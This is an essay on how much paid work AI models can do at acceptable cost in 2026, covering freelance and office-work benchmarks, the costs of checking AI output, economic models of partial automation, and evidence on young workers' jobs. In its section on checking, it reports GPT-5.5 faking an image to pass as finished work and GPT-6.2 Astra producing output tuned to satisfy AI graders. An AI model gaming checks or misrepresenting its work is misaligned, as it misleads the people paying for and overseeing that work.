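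Cotra's milestone of self-sufficient AI depends on how AI is used as well as what it can do. Even a highly capable AI might not survive without people if they still ran the power stations. Cotra sees this dependence on use as an advantage, because she expects companies to automate their supply chains as soon as they can. The milestone suits her purpose, since an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. It would be a poor warning for office workers, who could lose most of their tasks long before a robot could run a quartz mine.

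The automation of AI research is the threshold that is hardest to reconcile with the task argument. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted in February that the effective workforces of leading AI companies would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a few years, as AI did more of the research. There is also a real mathematical threshold, because progress sustains its own acceleration only if the feedback is strong enough. Automating the last few research tasks also matters far more than automating the first few, because whatever people still have to do limits the overall pace.

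Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. In AI Snake Oil they write that they could be wrong to doubt unlimited self-improvement, and they want early warning systems for it. They add that definitions of AGI would not provide that warning, since a system could qualify as AGI while being far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without qualifying. So their main claim holds for AGI, but not for every possible threshold.

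### AI research is a set of tasks too

In 2019, Drexler used the task view to argue that a takeoff was possible, though people often use it to argue against one. He assumed that advances in AI would gradually automate and speed up all human tasks, including whatever parts of AI research people still do. He called this the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. Many specialised tools could each do part of the research, so this path doesn't require a single system that rewrites itself or matches the breadth of human abilities.

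His conclusion assumes that AI can automate every task, including choosing what to study. But the cost rule gives another reason to expect that parts of AI research will be among the first tasks automated. Suppose speeding up a program takes an engineer a day, which costs $2,000, while an AI attempt costs $50 and an automatic test costs $10. The AI breaks even at a success rate of 3%, because each failure wastes only $60. By contrast, if a new training method needs a $100,000 run to test, each bad idea wastes $100,000.

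A company could therefore automate much of its research while most other employers still found AI's work too expensive to check. Narayanan, in AI as Normal Technology, separates self-improvement, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence, which people often treat as one thing. He argues that none of them implies any of the others. Self-improvement in the near future might greatly increase AI's speed and efficiency, which are easy to measure, without making it much more creative.

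Narayanan is right that none of these follows automatically from another, but one can still make another more likely. If AI systems doing research made models cheaper and less prone to error, many ordinary tasks would cost less and more employers would find AI worth using. These improvements would have less effect where the delay comes from steps in the physical world. Narayanan's example is a new medical treatment, which often needs 10 to 15 years of trials with thousands of patients.

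## Which tasks can AI do at acceptable cost now?

In late 2026, AI can do routine programming for a little over a dollar a task. The best model completes about two in five freelance projects well enough for a client to accept them, but none of the models Epoch AI tried could replace one of its employees. Checking the results and redoing the failures often costs far more than running the AI.

### Freelance projects

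The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is probably the test closest to paid work, because it consists of projects that professionals had already completed. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work. The final set has 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The average project had taken a person 28.9 hours and cost about $633, though the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. The index excludes work that involves talking to the client, working in a team or waiting for results.

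Three evaluators compare each AI result with the freelancer's, and the majority decides. The AI succeeds if its work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of all AI results, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One common failure was a video far shorter than the client wanted, such as 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

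By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of that rise came from a better set-up, which gave each agent up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise its drafts. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1, which had come out only ten weeks earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%, so a firm using either would have got acceptable work about half as often as with Fable 5.2.

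### Professional documents and office work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers more typical office work. It includes 44 occupations that account for a large share of wages and consist mostly of computer work, drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. For 220 of these tasks, other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. They rated the work of the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

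OpenAI now also uses GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. How much this helps an employer depends on the starting score. A rise from 50% to 56% would still leave almost half the work to redo, while a rise from 90% to 96% would remove more than half of the failures.

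In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, to see whether they could automate its jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarise the result as "not yet". Hong's November trial, which included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the same result. Epoch's tasks are not typical of the economy, but almost any employer expects employees to do nearly all the tasks in their job. Even an AI with an independent 90% chance of success on each of 11 tasks would complete all of them only 31% of the time.

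### Why do the scores differ so much?

In autumn 2025, GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons on GDPval but completed only 1.7% of the RLI's projects. Much of this gap comes from differences in the kind of work they test. Many RLI projects involve 3D models, video or sound, and agents often couldn't check whether their output looked or sounded right. GDPval has more documents and spreadsheets, which suit language models better.

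Project length seems to matter less. RLI projects take people about four times as long on average as GDPval tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that a model's success rate on the RLI doesn't fall as projects get longer. Agents can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. On GDPval, by contrast, models did best on tasks under two hours long.

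The two benchmarks also define success differently. GDPval's graders choose the better of two pieces of work, and two experts agree only 71% of the time. When OpenAI asked other experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favored GPT-5's work. A model can therefore gain many points from close comparisons. The RLI's evaluators decide whether a client would accept the work, and they agree 94% of the time, partly because most of the failures in 2025 were obvious.

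GDPval also gives the model everything it needs to know. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. In an ordinary office, somebody has to write the full instructions or explain the job as the work proceeds.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their own test, GDPx, covers fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. This is a sensible way to track the best models, but a high score in those fields would be little guide to whether AI can do an estate agent's work. Measuring how much of all paid work AI can do requires a sample chosen by wages, as GDPval's was.

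### What does an attempt cost?

The clearest prices are for programming tasks. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested models on tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, with a median time of 5.4 minutes. The 63 runs cost $75 in total, or about $1.29 per success. An engineer paid $120 an hour earns that in about 39 seconds.

A small gain in ability can more than double the price. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that on CursorBench, another programming test, Claude Opus 5 scored 70% at $8.23 per task, while Fable 5 at its highest setting scored 70.5% at $17.32. If the score is the share of tasks solved, Fable 5 would solve one more task in every 200, and those 200 tasks would cost an extra $1,818. That could be worth paying to fix a fault that has shut down a bank, but not to change the colour of a button. Kan and colleagues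 write that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks, and Anthropic recommends starting with the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday work.

On the RLI, agents could spend up to $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, so a firm that spent $150 trying it before hiring a freelancer would break even only if the freelancer charged at least $949, not counting the time spent checking. If Fable 5.2 also cost $150 an attempt, its 41.3% success rate would lower that figure to $363. The firm would still lose money on the median project, for which a freelancer charges $200. These are cautious estimates, because most projects didn't reach the spending limit.

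### Are the newest agents becoming too expensive?

Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that the best results may be getting less affordable even as AI improves. He uses a METR chart that shows how the length of task an agent can do rises with the amount spent. He divides the cost of an attempt by the time the task takes a person, which gives an hourly rate to compare with an engineer's pay.

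Each agent has a "sweet spot", the task length at which this rate is lowest. Beyond it, longer tasks need disproportionately more computing power, until extra spending achieves almost nothing. An eight-hour task done by a human engineer costs only about eight times as much as a one-hour task.

| | Cost per human hour on shorter tasks | Cost per human hour near the agent's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
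| GPT-5 | $13 | $120 |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |
| Human engineer | $120 | about $120 |

Failures make the comparison worse for AI. At $120 an hour, GPT-5 costs $240 to attempt a two-hour task, and about half of such attempts fail. If failures were random, a success would take two attempts on average and cost $480, twice what the engineer charges.

Ord also found that agents capable of longer tasks tended to cost more per hour, even at their sweet spots. He concludes that costs are probably rising exponentially and that practical uses will fall further behind METR's trend. He calls the evidence moderate. The chart covers few models, and METR's prices for OpenAI's models were estimates that could be several times too high. Ord also didn't plot hourly costs against release dates, which would have tested his claim more directly.

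The cost also depends heavily on the task. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than a professional on GDPval, not counting the cost of checking its work. A professional's work cost $361 on average and took 6.7 hours, so GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per task, or 11 cents for each hour the professional took. That is about a thousandth of the $120 in Ord's table for the same model. METR was trying to find the most an agent could do, so it kept spending until performance stopped improving, which a firm that wants a sales report has no reason to do.

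Ord's argument is also about the cost of the best available performance, while an employer usually needs a particular level of ability. According to an Epoch AI report that Stewart (2026) describes in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a fixed level of ability is falling faster for AI than for any other transformative technology in history. About eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than it on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI had lowered the price per *token*, the unit of text that AI companies charge for, by only 20%, so most of the saving must have come from using fewer tokens or cheaper kinds of token.

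Both trends can continue together. Suppose a new ability costs three times as much as a human when it first appears, and the price of a fixed ability falls tenfold a year. It would match the human price in about six months. If it started at 30 times the human price, it would take about 18 months. The gap between what AI can do and what firms can afford grows only if the starting price rises relative to human pay, and even a tenfold rise would add just one year. If prices fell only threefold a year, the same rise would add about two years.

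### Checking often costs more than the AI

A price 474 times lower didn't lead to savings of anything like that size. It took an expert 109 minutes on average to check GPT-5's work on a GDPval task, at a cost of $86. Patwardhan and colleagues then assume that a professional does the task from scratch whenever the AI's work isn't good enough. The first two rows below use their figures, and the others change one figure at a time:

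| | Expected cost per task |
|---|---|
| Professional alone | $361 |
| GPT-5, then a professional if it fails | $307 |
| The same, with GPT-5 free of charge | $306 |
| The same, with checking twice as fast | $264 |
| The same, with an 80% success rate | $159 |

GPT-5 made the work only 1.18 times cheaper. GPT-4o cost about 7 cents a task, but it succeeded so rarely that using it raised the total cost to about $402. Letting GPT-5 retry until its work passed a check would have reduced the cost to about $222. That estimate assumes every attempt has the same chance of success, which can't be true of tasks the model always gets wrong.

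These estimates may be too pessimistic about AI, because they leave out what firms spend on checking people's work, and because a professional who sees a flawed draft can often correct it instead of starting again. When experts graded the severity of GPT-5's losses, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". But the estimates also leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. Experts put about 3% of GPT-5's losses in that category, or roughly one in 55 of all its results. If reviewers missed a third of these, an average cost of about $9,000 per missed mistake would cancel the $54 saving per task.

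AI can't yet be trusted to check the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the RLI and adjusted it until its overall success rate for earlier models matched that of human evaluators. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, but people had scored it at 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that wasn't in its 3D model. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, and agents are still poor at operating 3D software. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help a firm choose between them, but it can't decide whether a piece of work is finished.

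Work from more capable models isn't necessarily easier to check. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. Such work can pass an automatic check and still be useless to the person who asked for it.

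### How dependable are current models?

An average success rate doesn't show whether a firm can rely on a model every time. AA-AnalystAgent, a spreadsheet test with tasks such as calculating what California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport, comes closer because it repeats each question five times. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK. If its errors were random and equally likely on every question, it would be right about 91% of the time on a single attempt, and taking the most common of five answers would remove nearly all the errors. If it always got the same questions right and the rest wrong, it would be right 62.5% of the time on a single attempt, and taking the most common answer would remove none of the errors.

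High reliability is especially hard to reach on long tasks. Suppose an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, and has a 50% chance of finishing one that takes a person 16 hours. It would have an 80% chance of finishing a task of about 5 hours, but a 99% chance only on tasks of up to 14 minutes. This model fits programming better than the RLI's projects, where longer work isn't harder for AI. It also assumes that the agent never corrects its own mistakes.

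A single error can make a legal document worthless. On the Harvey LAB-AA legal test, a submission with an invented citation or any other material factual error scores zero on the main measure. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2, at about a sixth of the cost. Fable 5.2 is slightly ahead on several general rankings, so a law firm that bought the top-ranked model could pay about six times as much for worse legal work.

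### What does it cost to set up?

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg et al., 2024) compared the cost of building and running computer vision systems, which interpret images, with the wages they would save. It found that tasks worth automating made up only 23% of the wages US businesses pay for work that such systems could do. In the paper's example, a bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than a custom system would cost.

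General models have changed this calculation because the AI company pays for most of the training and spreads the cost over millions of users. The bakery could now send photographs to an existing model and pay a small fee for each. It would still need a camera in the right place, someone to act on the answers and enough trials to know how often the model misses a bad batch. The 23% figure is out of date for many tasks, but small firms still have to spread their own costs over fewer hours of work.

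Set-up can also affect the quality of results. Black squares appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs on GDPval. OpenAI got rid of them with detailed instructions telling the model to inspect its pages before submitting them. Together with other changes to the instructions, this raised the model's win rate by 5 percentage points. Large firms can pay somebody to find improvements like these, and software companies can build them into products for smaller firms.

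AI may also take a long time to do ordinary computer chores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model takes roughly 40 minutes per task on the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark, down from about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is fast enough for updating customer records overnight, but too slow when a customer is waiting on the phone.

The following table sorts the main kinds of work by what AI can do and whether it is likely to save money:

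| Type of work | Ability in late 2026 | Likely to cost less than a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Routine programming with automatic tests | High: 92% of runs in the Rails test | Yes, at little more than $1 per success |
| Self-contained reports, slides and spreadsheets | Good, but with errors that are hard to predict | Usually, if checking is quick and mistakes are cheap |
| Routine computer chores | Fairly high: 73% to 89% on two versions of OSWorld | Yes, if delays don't matter and errors are easy to undo |
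| Freelance design, video and 3D projects | Mixed: 41% of RLI projects for the best model, about 21% for its nearest rivals | Mainly on expensive projects |
| Legal and medical work with severe penalties for error | Uneven, and dependent on the model | Only with expert checking, which may cancel the saving |
| The whole job of an office employee | Below Epoch's standard in every model it tried | Not yet |

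## What happens to jobs and output when AI can do some tasks but not others?

If AI makes 80% of a job's hours instant but can't shorten the other 20%, a worker can produce at most five times as much. Whether the employer needs fewer workers depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Similar arithmetic applies to whole economies, which helps explain why AI can prove famous conjectures while its measured effects on employment and output remain small. The clearest change so far is weaker hiring of young people in some US occupations, and economists don't know how much of it AI has caused.

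### The last hours of the week

Suppose a consultant spends 32 hours a week writing one report and 8 hours discussing it with the client. If AI can write the report instantly, each report takes the consultant only 8 hours, so the consultant can finish at most five in a 40-hour week, however good the AI gets at writing. If the consultant also has to spend 4 hours checking each report, the maximum falls to about three.

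If AI also takes over half of the client discussions, and none of its work needs checking, the consultant can finish ten reports a week. Automating those 4 hours adds five reports, while automating the first 32 hours added only four.

### Why employment depends on demand

A firm with 100 such consultants could use the fivefold gain to write 500 reports a week, or it could write the original 100 with 20 people. The table shows how many consultants the industry would need for every 100 it has now, if firms pass on all their savings to customers:

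| Rise in sales for each 1% fall in price | Consultants needed if their pay is the whole cost | Consultants needed if their pay is half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5% | 45 | 26 |
| 1% | 100 | 33 |
| 1.5% | 224 | 43 |

In the last column the price falls by only 40%, because office and other expenses stay the same. To keep all 100 people employed, sales would have to rise by about 3.2% for each 1% fall in price. Large productivity gains can therefore cut employment even in an industry whose customers respond strongly to lower prices.

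According to *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023), replacing people with machines in some tasks has two opposing effects. It lowers costs, which raises productivity, but it also takes work away from the people who did those tasks.

Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". The economist Joshua Gans examines this claim in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group. He points out that lawyers whose work is 90% automated might serve more clients, or there might be less legal work and fewer lawyers.

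Pay and employment can move in opposite directions. Gans cites work by David Autor and Neil Thompson on whether automation removes the expert or inexpert part of an occupation. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is unusual cases and conversations with clients. Fewer people can do that work, so wages may rise while employment falls. If software takes over the hardest part instead, more people qualify, and employment may rise while wages fall.

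### Jobs in which one bad task spoils the rest

The consultant example treats the remaining 20% as fixed, but people may do that work better once they have more time for it. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models this possibility. It extends the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In an *O-ring* job, the quality of the result depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together, so one bad task can ruin it. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas observes that you can't have a cook who follows only most of the steps of a recipe.

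Suppose an analyst has 8 hours to split between research and a presentation. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the work is the two qualities multiplied together. Spending 4 hours on each gives a value of 4 × 4 = 16. A machine that does the research at a quality of 3 does it worse than the analyst did, but the analyst can then spend all 8 hours on the presentation, which raises the value to 3 × 8 = 24.

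A simple measure of exposure would count half of this job as at risk, even though the analyst has become more valuable to the firm. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such measures overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other in this way, and that workers' income can rise when only some of their tasks are automated.

The result changes if the machine can also give the presentation:

| Quality of the machine at both tasks | Value with the analyst presenting | Value with no analyst | Difference the analyst makes |
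|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 3 | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| 7 | 56 | 49 | 7 |
| 8 | 64 | 64 | 0 |

If the machine could only do research, the firm would get nothing without the analyst, who would account for the full 24, 40 or 56. Once the machine can also present, the firm has an alternative, and the analyst loses bargaining power well before the machine presents as well as they do. Gans similarly warns that wages become harder to predict once full automation is credible.

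Dependence between tasks can also make adoption sudden. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model in which AI can carry out a run of consecutive steps as a "chain". Suppose AI is better than a person at the first and third steps of a process and slightly worse at the second. Having a person do the second step requires two handovers, which may cost more than the person's better work is worth. A firm might therefore automate none of the steps for years and then all three at once.

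The O-ring account fits jobs in which extra attention improves the result, such as negotiation or diagnosis. It fits data entry much less well, because giving a clerk twice as long to type an address doesn't improve the result.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to economic growth. They call the scarcest tasks *weak links*, because an economy with unlimited software still needs people to rewire buildings and look after patients. They treat tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ of about 0.3. If tasks that account for a share $s$ of all costs become free and unlimited, output is multiplied by

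$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Software makes up about 2% of US output, so making it free and unlimited would raise output by less than 1%. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of the economy, would raise output by only 18%. These results assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, which means that more of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. With an elasticity of 0.75, automating cognitive work would more than triple output.

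The formula also assumes that the amount of all other work stays the same. In effect, people who lose cognitive jobs produce nothing elsewhere. If all the people and equipment that AI frees moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, the exponent would be $1/(1-\sigma)$, and the gains would be much larger:

| Share of today's costs automated | Output if nobody moves | Output if everyone moves |
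|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.03 times |
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 2 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 720 times |

The true values probably lie between the two columns, because many accountants would make poor electricians. In both columns, going from 95% to 99% adds more than the first 80%.

Free and unlimited machines are an extreme case. Firms normally switch to a machine when it costs about the same as a person, so the economy gains almost nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, 87% of later US productivity growth in private business would not have happened.

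They then simulate a feedback loop in which automation produces ideas and ideas allow more automation. If machines improve as fast as they have across private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

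These simulations rely on rough measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks firms had automated in each period, a method they call "heroic". They also assume that research needs the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy. This is an important difference from the model by Davidson and colleagues, in which software research can advance much faster than other sectors. Free software adds little to output in the weak-links calculation partly because the calculation includes what software contributes today but leaves out how it could help make better AI.

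Some critics expect automation to come sooner. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the version of Jones's fastest scenario discussed there. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to how seriously they take bottlenecks.

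Although weak links slow some effects of AI, Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they may bring its dangers sooner, because damaging one essential part of a system can disable the rest. An AI that was superhuman only at software could do great harm by helping someone hack the financial system.

### What if almost everything becomes automated?

The weak-links model itself produces explosive growth if machines eventually do every task, and the share of income that goes to the owners of capital then reaches 100%. Economists who expect much larger effects can therefore accept the model and expect the last tasks to be automated sooner.

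In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity and study what happens to wages as machines take over harder and harder ones. The result depends on whether automation or investment moves faster. When firms build new equipment quickly, the remaining human tasks become more valuable and wages rise. When automation moves faster than investment, displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks, and wages can fall even though people still have plenty to do. In the long run, wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but they collapse if machines can do everything.

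Restrepo reaches a related conclusion in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He calls the work that growth depends on *bottleneck* work and the rest *supplementary*. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, and the economy grows as fast as computing power does. People may keep some supplementary jobs, but their wages approach the cost of the computing power that could replace them. If $3 of computing can do an hour of bookkeeping, an employer has no reason to pay a bookkeeper $30 for it. Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero.

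In both models, AGI is AI that can do all the work people do, so their predictions depend on the range of tasks AI can do and the cost of doing them.

### What has happened to young workers?

The most detailed US evidence comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms through June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks language models could do or help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

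Workers over 25 showed no comparable gap. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may substitute for knowledge people learn from books but complement what they learn from experience.

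They don't claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Search Engine Journal's *The Junior Hiring Gap Your 2027 Marketing Budget Should Name* reports that controlling for education halves the main estimate, from about −0.18 to −0.09. But the gap grew from 15% to 19% in the year to June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when technology firms are left out.

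A Danish study tests the explanation more directly because it identifies which workplaces adopted AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records. It compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after chatbots arrived. The average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the data rule out effects larger than 2%. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but the firms that adopted chatbots did not drive the decline.

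This is strong evidence against the simplest story, in which a firm buys a chatbot and stops hiring juniors. It doesn't rule out indirect effects, since a firm that uses AI well could take customers from a rival that then hires less. The records end in December 2024, when AI could do far less, so the Danish results are weak evidence about the effects of the newest systems.

More recent data are mixed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant increase in recent US graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 compared with older graduates or with young people who hadn't been to college. The payroll results could still be right if graduates who failed to get jobs exposed to AI found other work. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that youth hiring in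 Canada fell more in the jobs least exposed to AI (from 4% to 3.3%) than in those where AI could most easily replace people (from 3.2% to 3%). This is the opposite of the American pattern and suggests that something other than AI has weakened the market for young workers in Canada.

Goldman Sachs estimates that AI removes about 25,000 US jobs a month by replacing people and adds 9,000 by assisting them, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley*. The net loss of 16,000 a month is roughly 0.1% of US payroll employment a year, though the effect on people who lose their jobs can be much larger. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after AI-related layoffs* reports that people who lost jobs highly exposed to AI since the start of 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other laid-off workers. The bank had to infer which of these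 losses were due to AI, because the underlying survey doesn't record whether AI was the cause.

### What do executives report?

*Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, analyses survey answers from nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. Researchers at three central banks and an Australian university asked them the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. According to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 69% of the businesses used AI. But nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Executives who used AI themselves averaged about an hour and a half a week.

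The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7%. These forecasts are consistent with each other, because employment falls when sales grow less than output per worker. Employees, however, expected employment to rise by 0.5%. Neither group is especially qualified to forecast AI, and both answered before the 2026 models came out.

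*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a later survey of US executives, found that AI use was widespread but shallow, and that measured productivity gains lagged behind the gains executives perceived. The gains seem to come mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. This favours employment for as long as the pattern continues.

### How much has AI added to US output?

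Most of the effect on output so far comes from building AI, not from using it. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that data centre construction had raised US GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Spending above the earlier trend had reached 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't add to US output. He estimates that construction and the stock market boom that came with it together raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

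These estimates leave out any productivity gains from AI, so they can't show whether automating tasks has much effect on output. Furman thinks such gains are beginning but calls the signs "debatable and not large". His estimates show, however, that strong growth during an AI boom isn't evidence that AI is doing people's work.

Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the payroll study, is more optimistic. He puts US productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and argues that firms are starting to benefit from years of reorganisation. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* says that spending on AI infrastructure could account for much of the growth in output, and notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and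 the U.S. Economy* that the recent rise in productivity growth probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI, though they still expect large effects later.

The share of US national income that goes to workers looks more like what Korinek, Suh and Restrepo predicted. It was 52.8% between April and June 2026, the lowest on record, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a November speech covered by Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Urges Preparation For Possible 'Serious Short-Term Disruptions' In Labor Market*. But the share began to fall in 2001, and part of the recent drop is due to measurement problems. Barr also said that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far.

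### If AI keeps taking on more tasks

Suppose AI becomes able to do another 5% of today's paid work cheaply every year, while people keep arguing about whether it is AGI. Both groups of economists would expect output to accelerate. In the weak-links formula, raising the share of work AI can do from 20% to 25% increases output by about 3% if nobody moves to other work, while raising it from 90% to 95% increases output by about 35%. Growth therefore accelerates with steady progress on tasks, without a special threshold for AGI.

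The predictions differ about the later stages of automation. If some essential tasks always need people, those tasks take up a growing share of spending, wages remain a large share of income, and growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. If machines can take over those tasks too, growth keeps accelerating and labour's share of income collapses. The early years look much the same either way. In the slower simulation by Jones and Tonetti, the paths with full and incomplete automation are indistinguishable for 75 years, so small effects in 2026 are poor evidence against large ones later.

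Automating the last few tasks, then, raises total output far more than automating the many before them. But the first tasks can matter more to a particular worker. Routine, easily checked work is among the first that AI can do cheaply, so a 23-year-old whose job would have consisted of it may lose that job, while a senior colleague gains from the same change.

The losses may also arrive unevenly. Firms that could manage with fewer people often put off the decision while business is good. IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options* reports a November discussion in which Furman feared that, in a recession, companies could lay people off because of AI and never rehire them. Years of gradual progress on tasks could then affect the employment figures within a few months.
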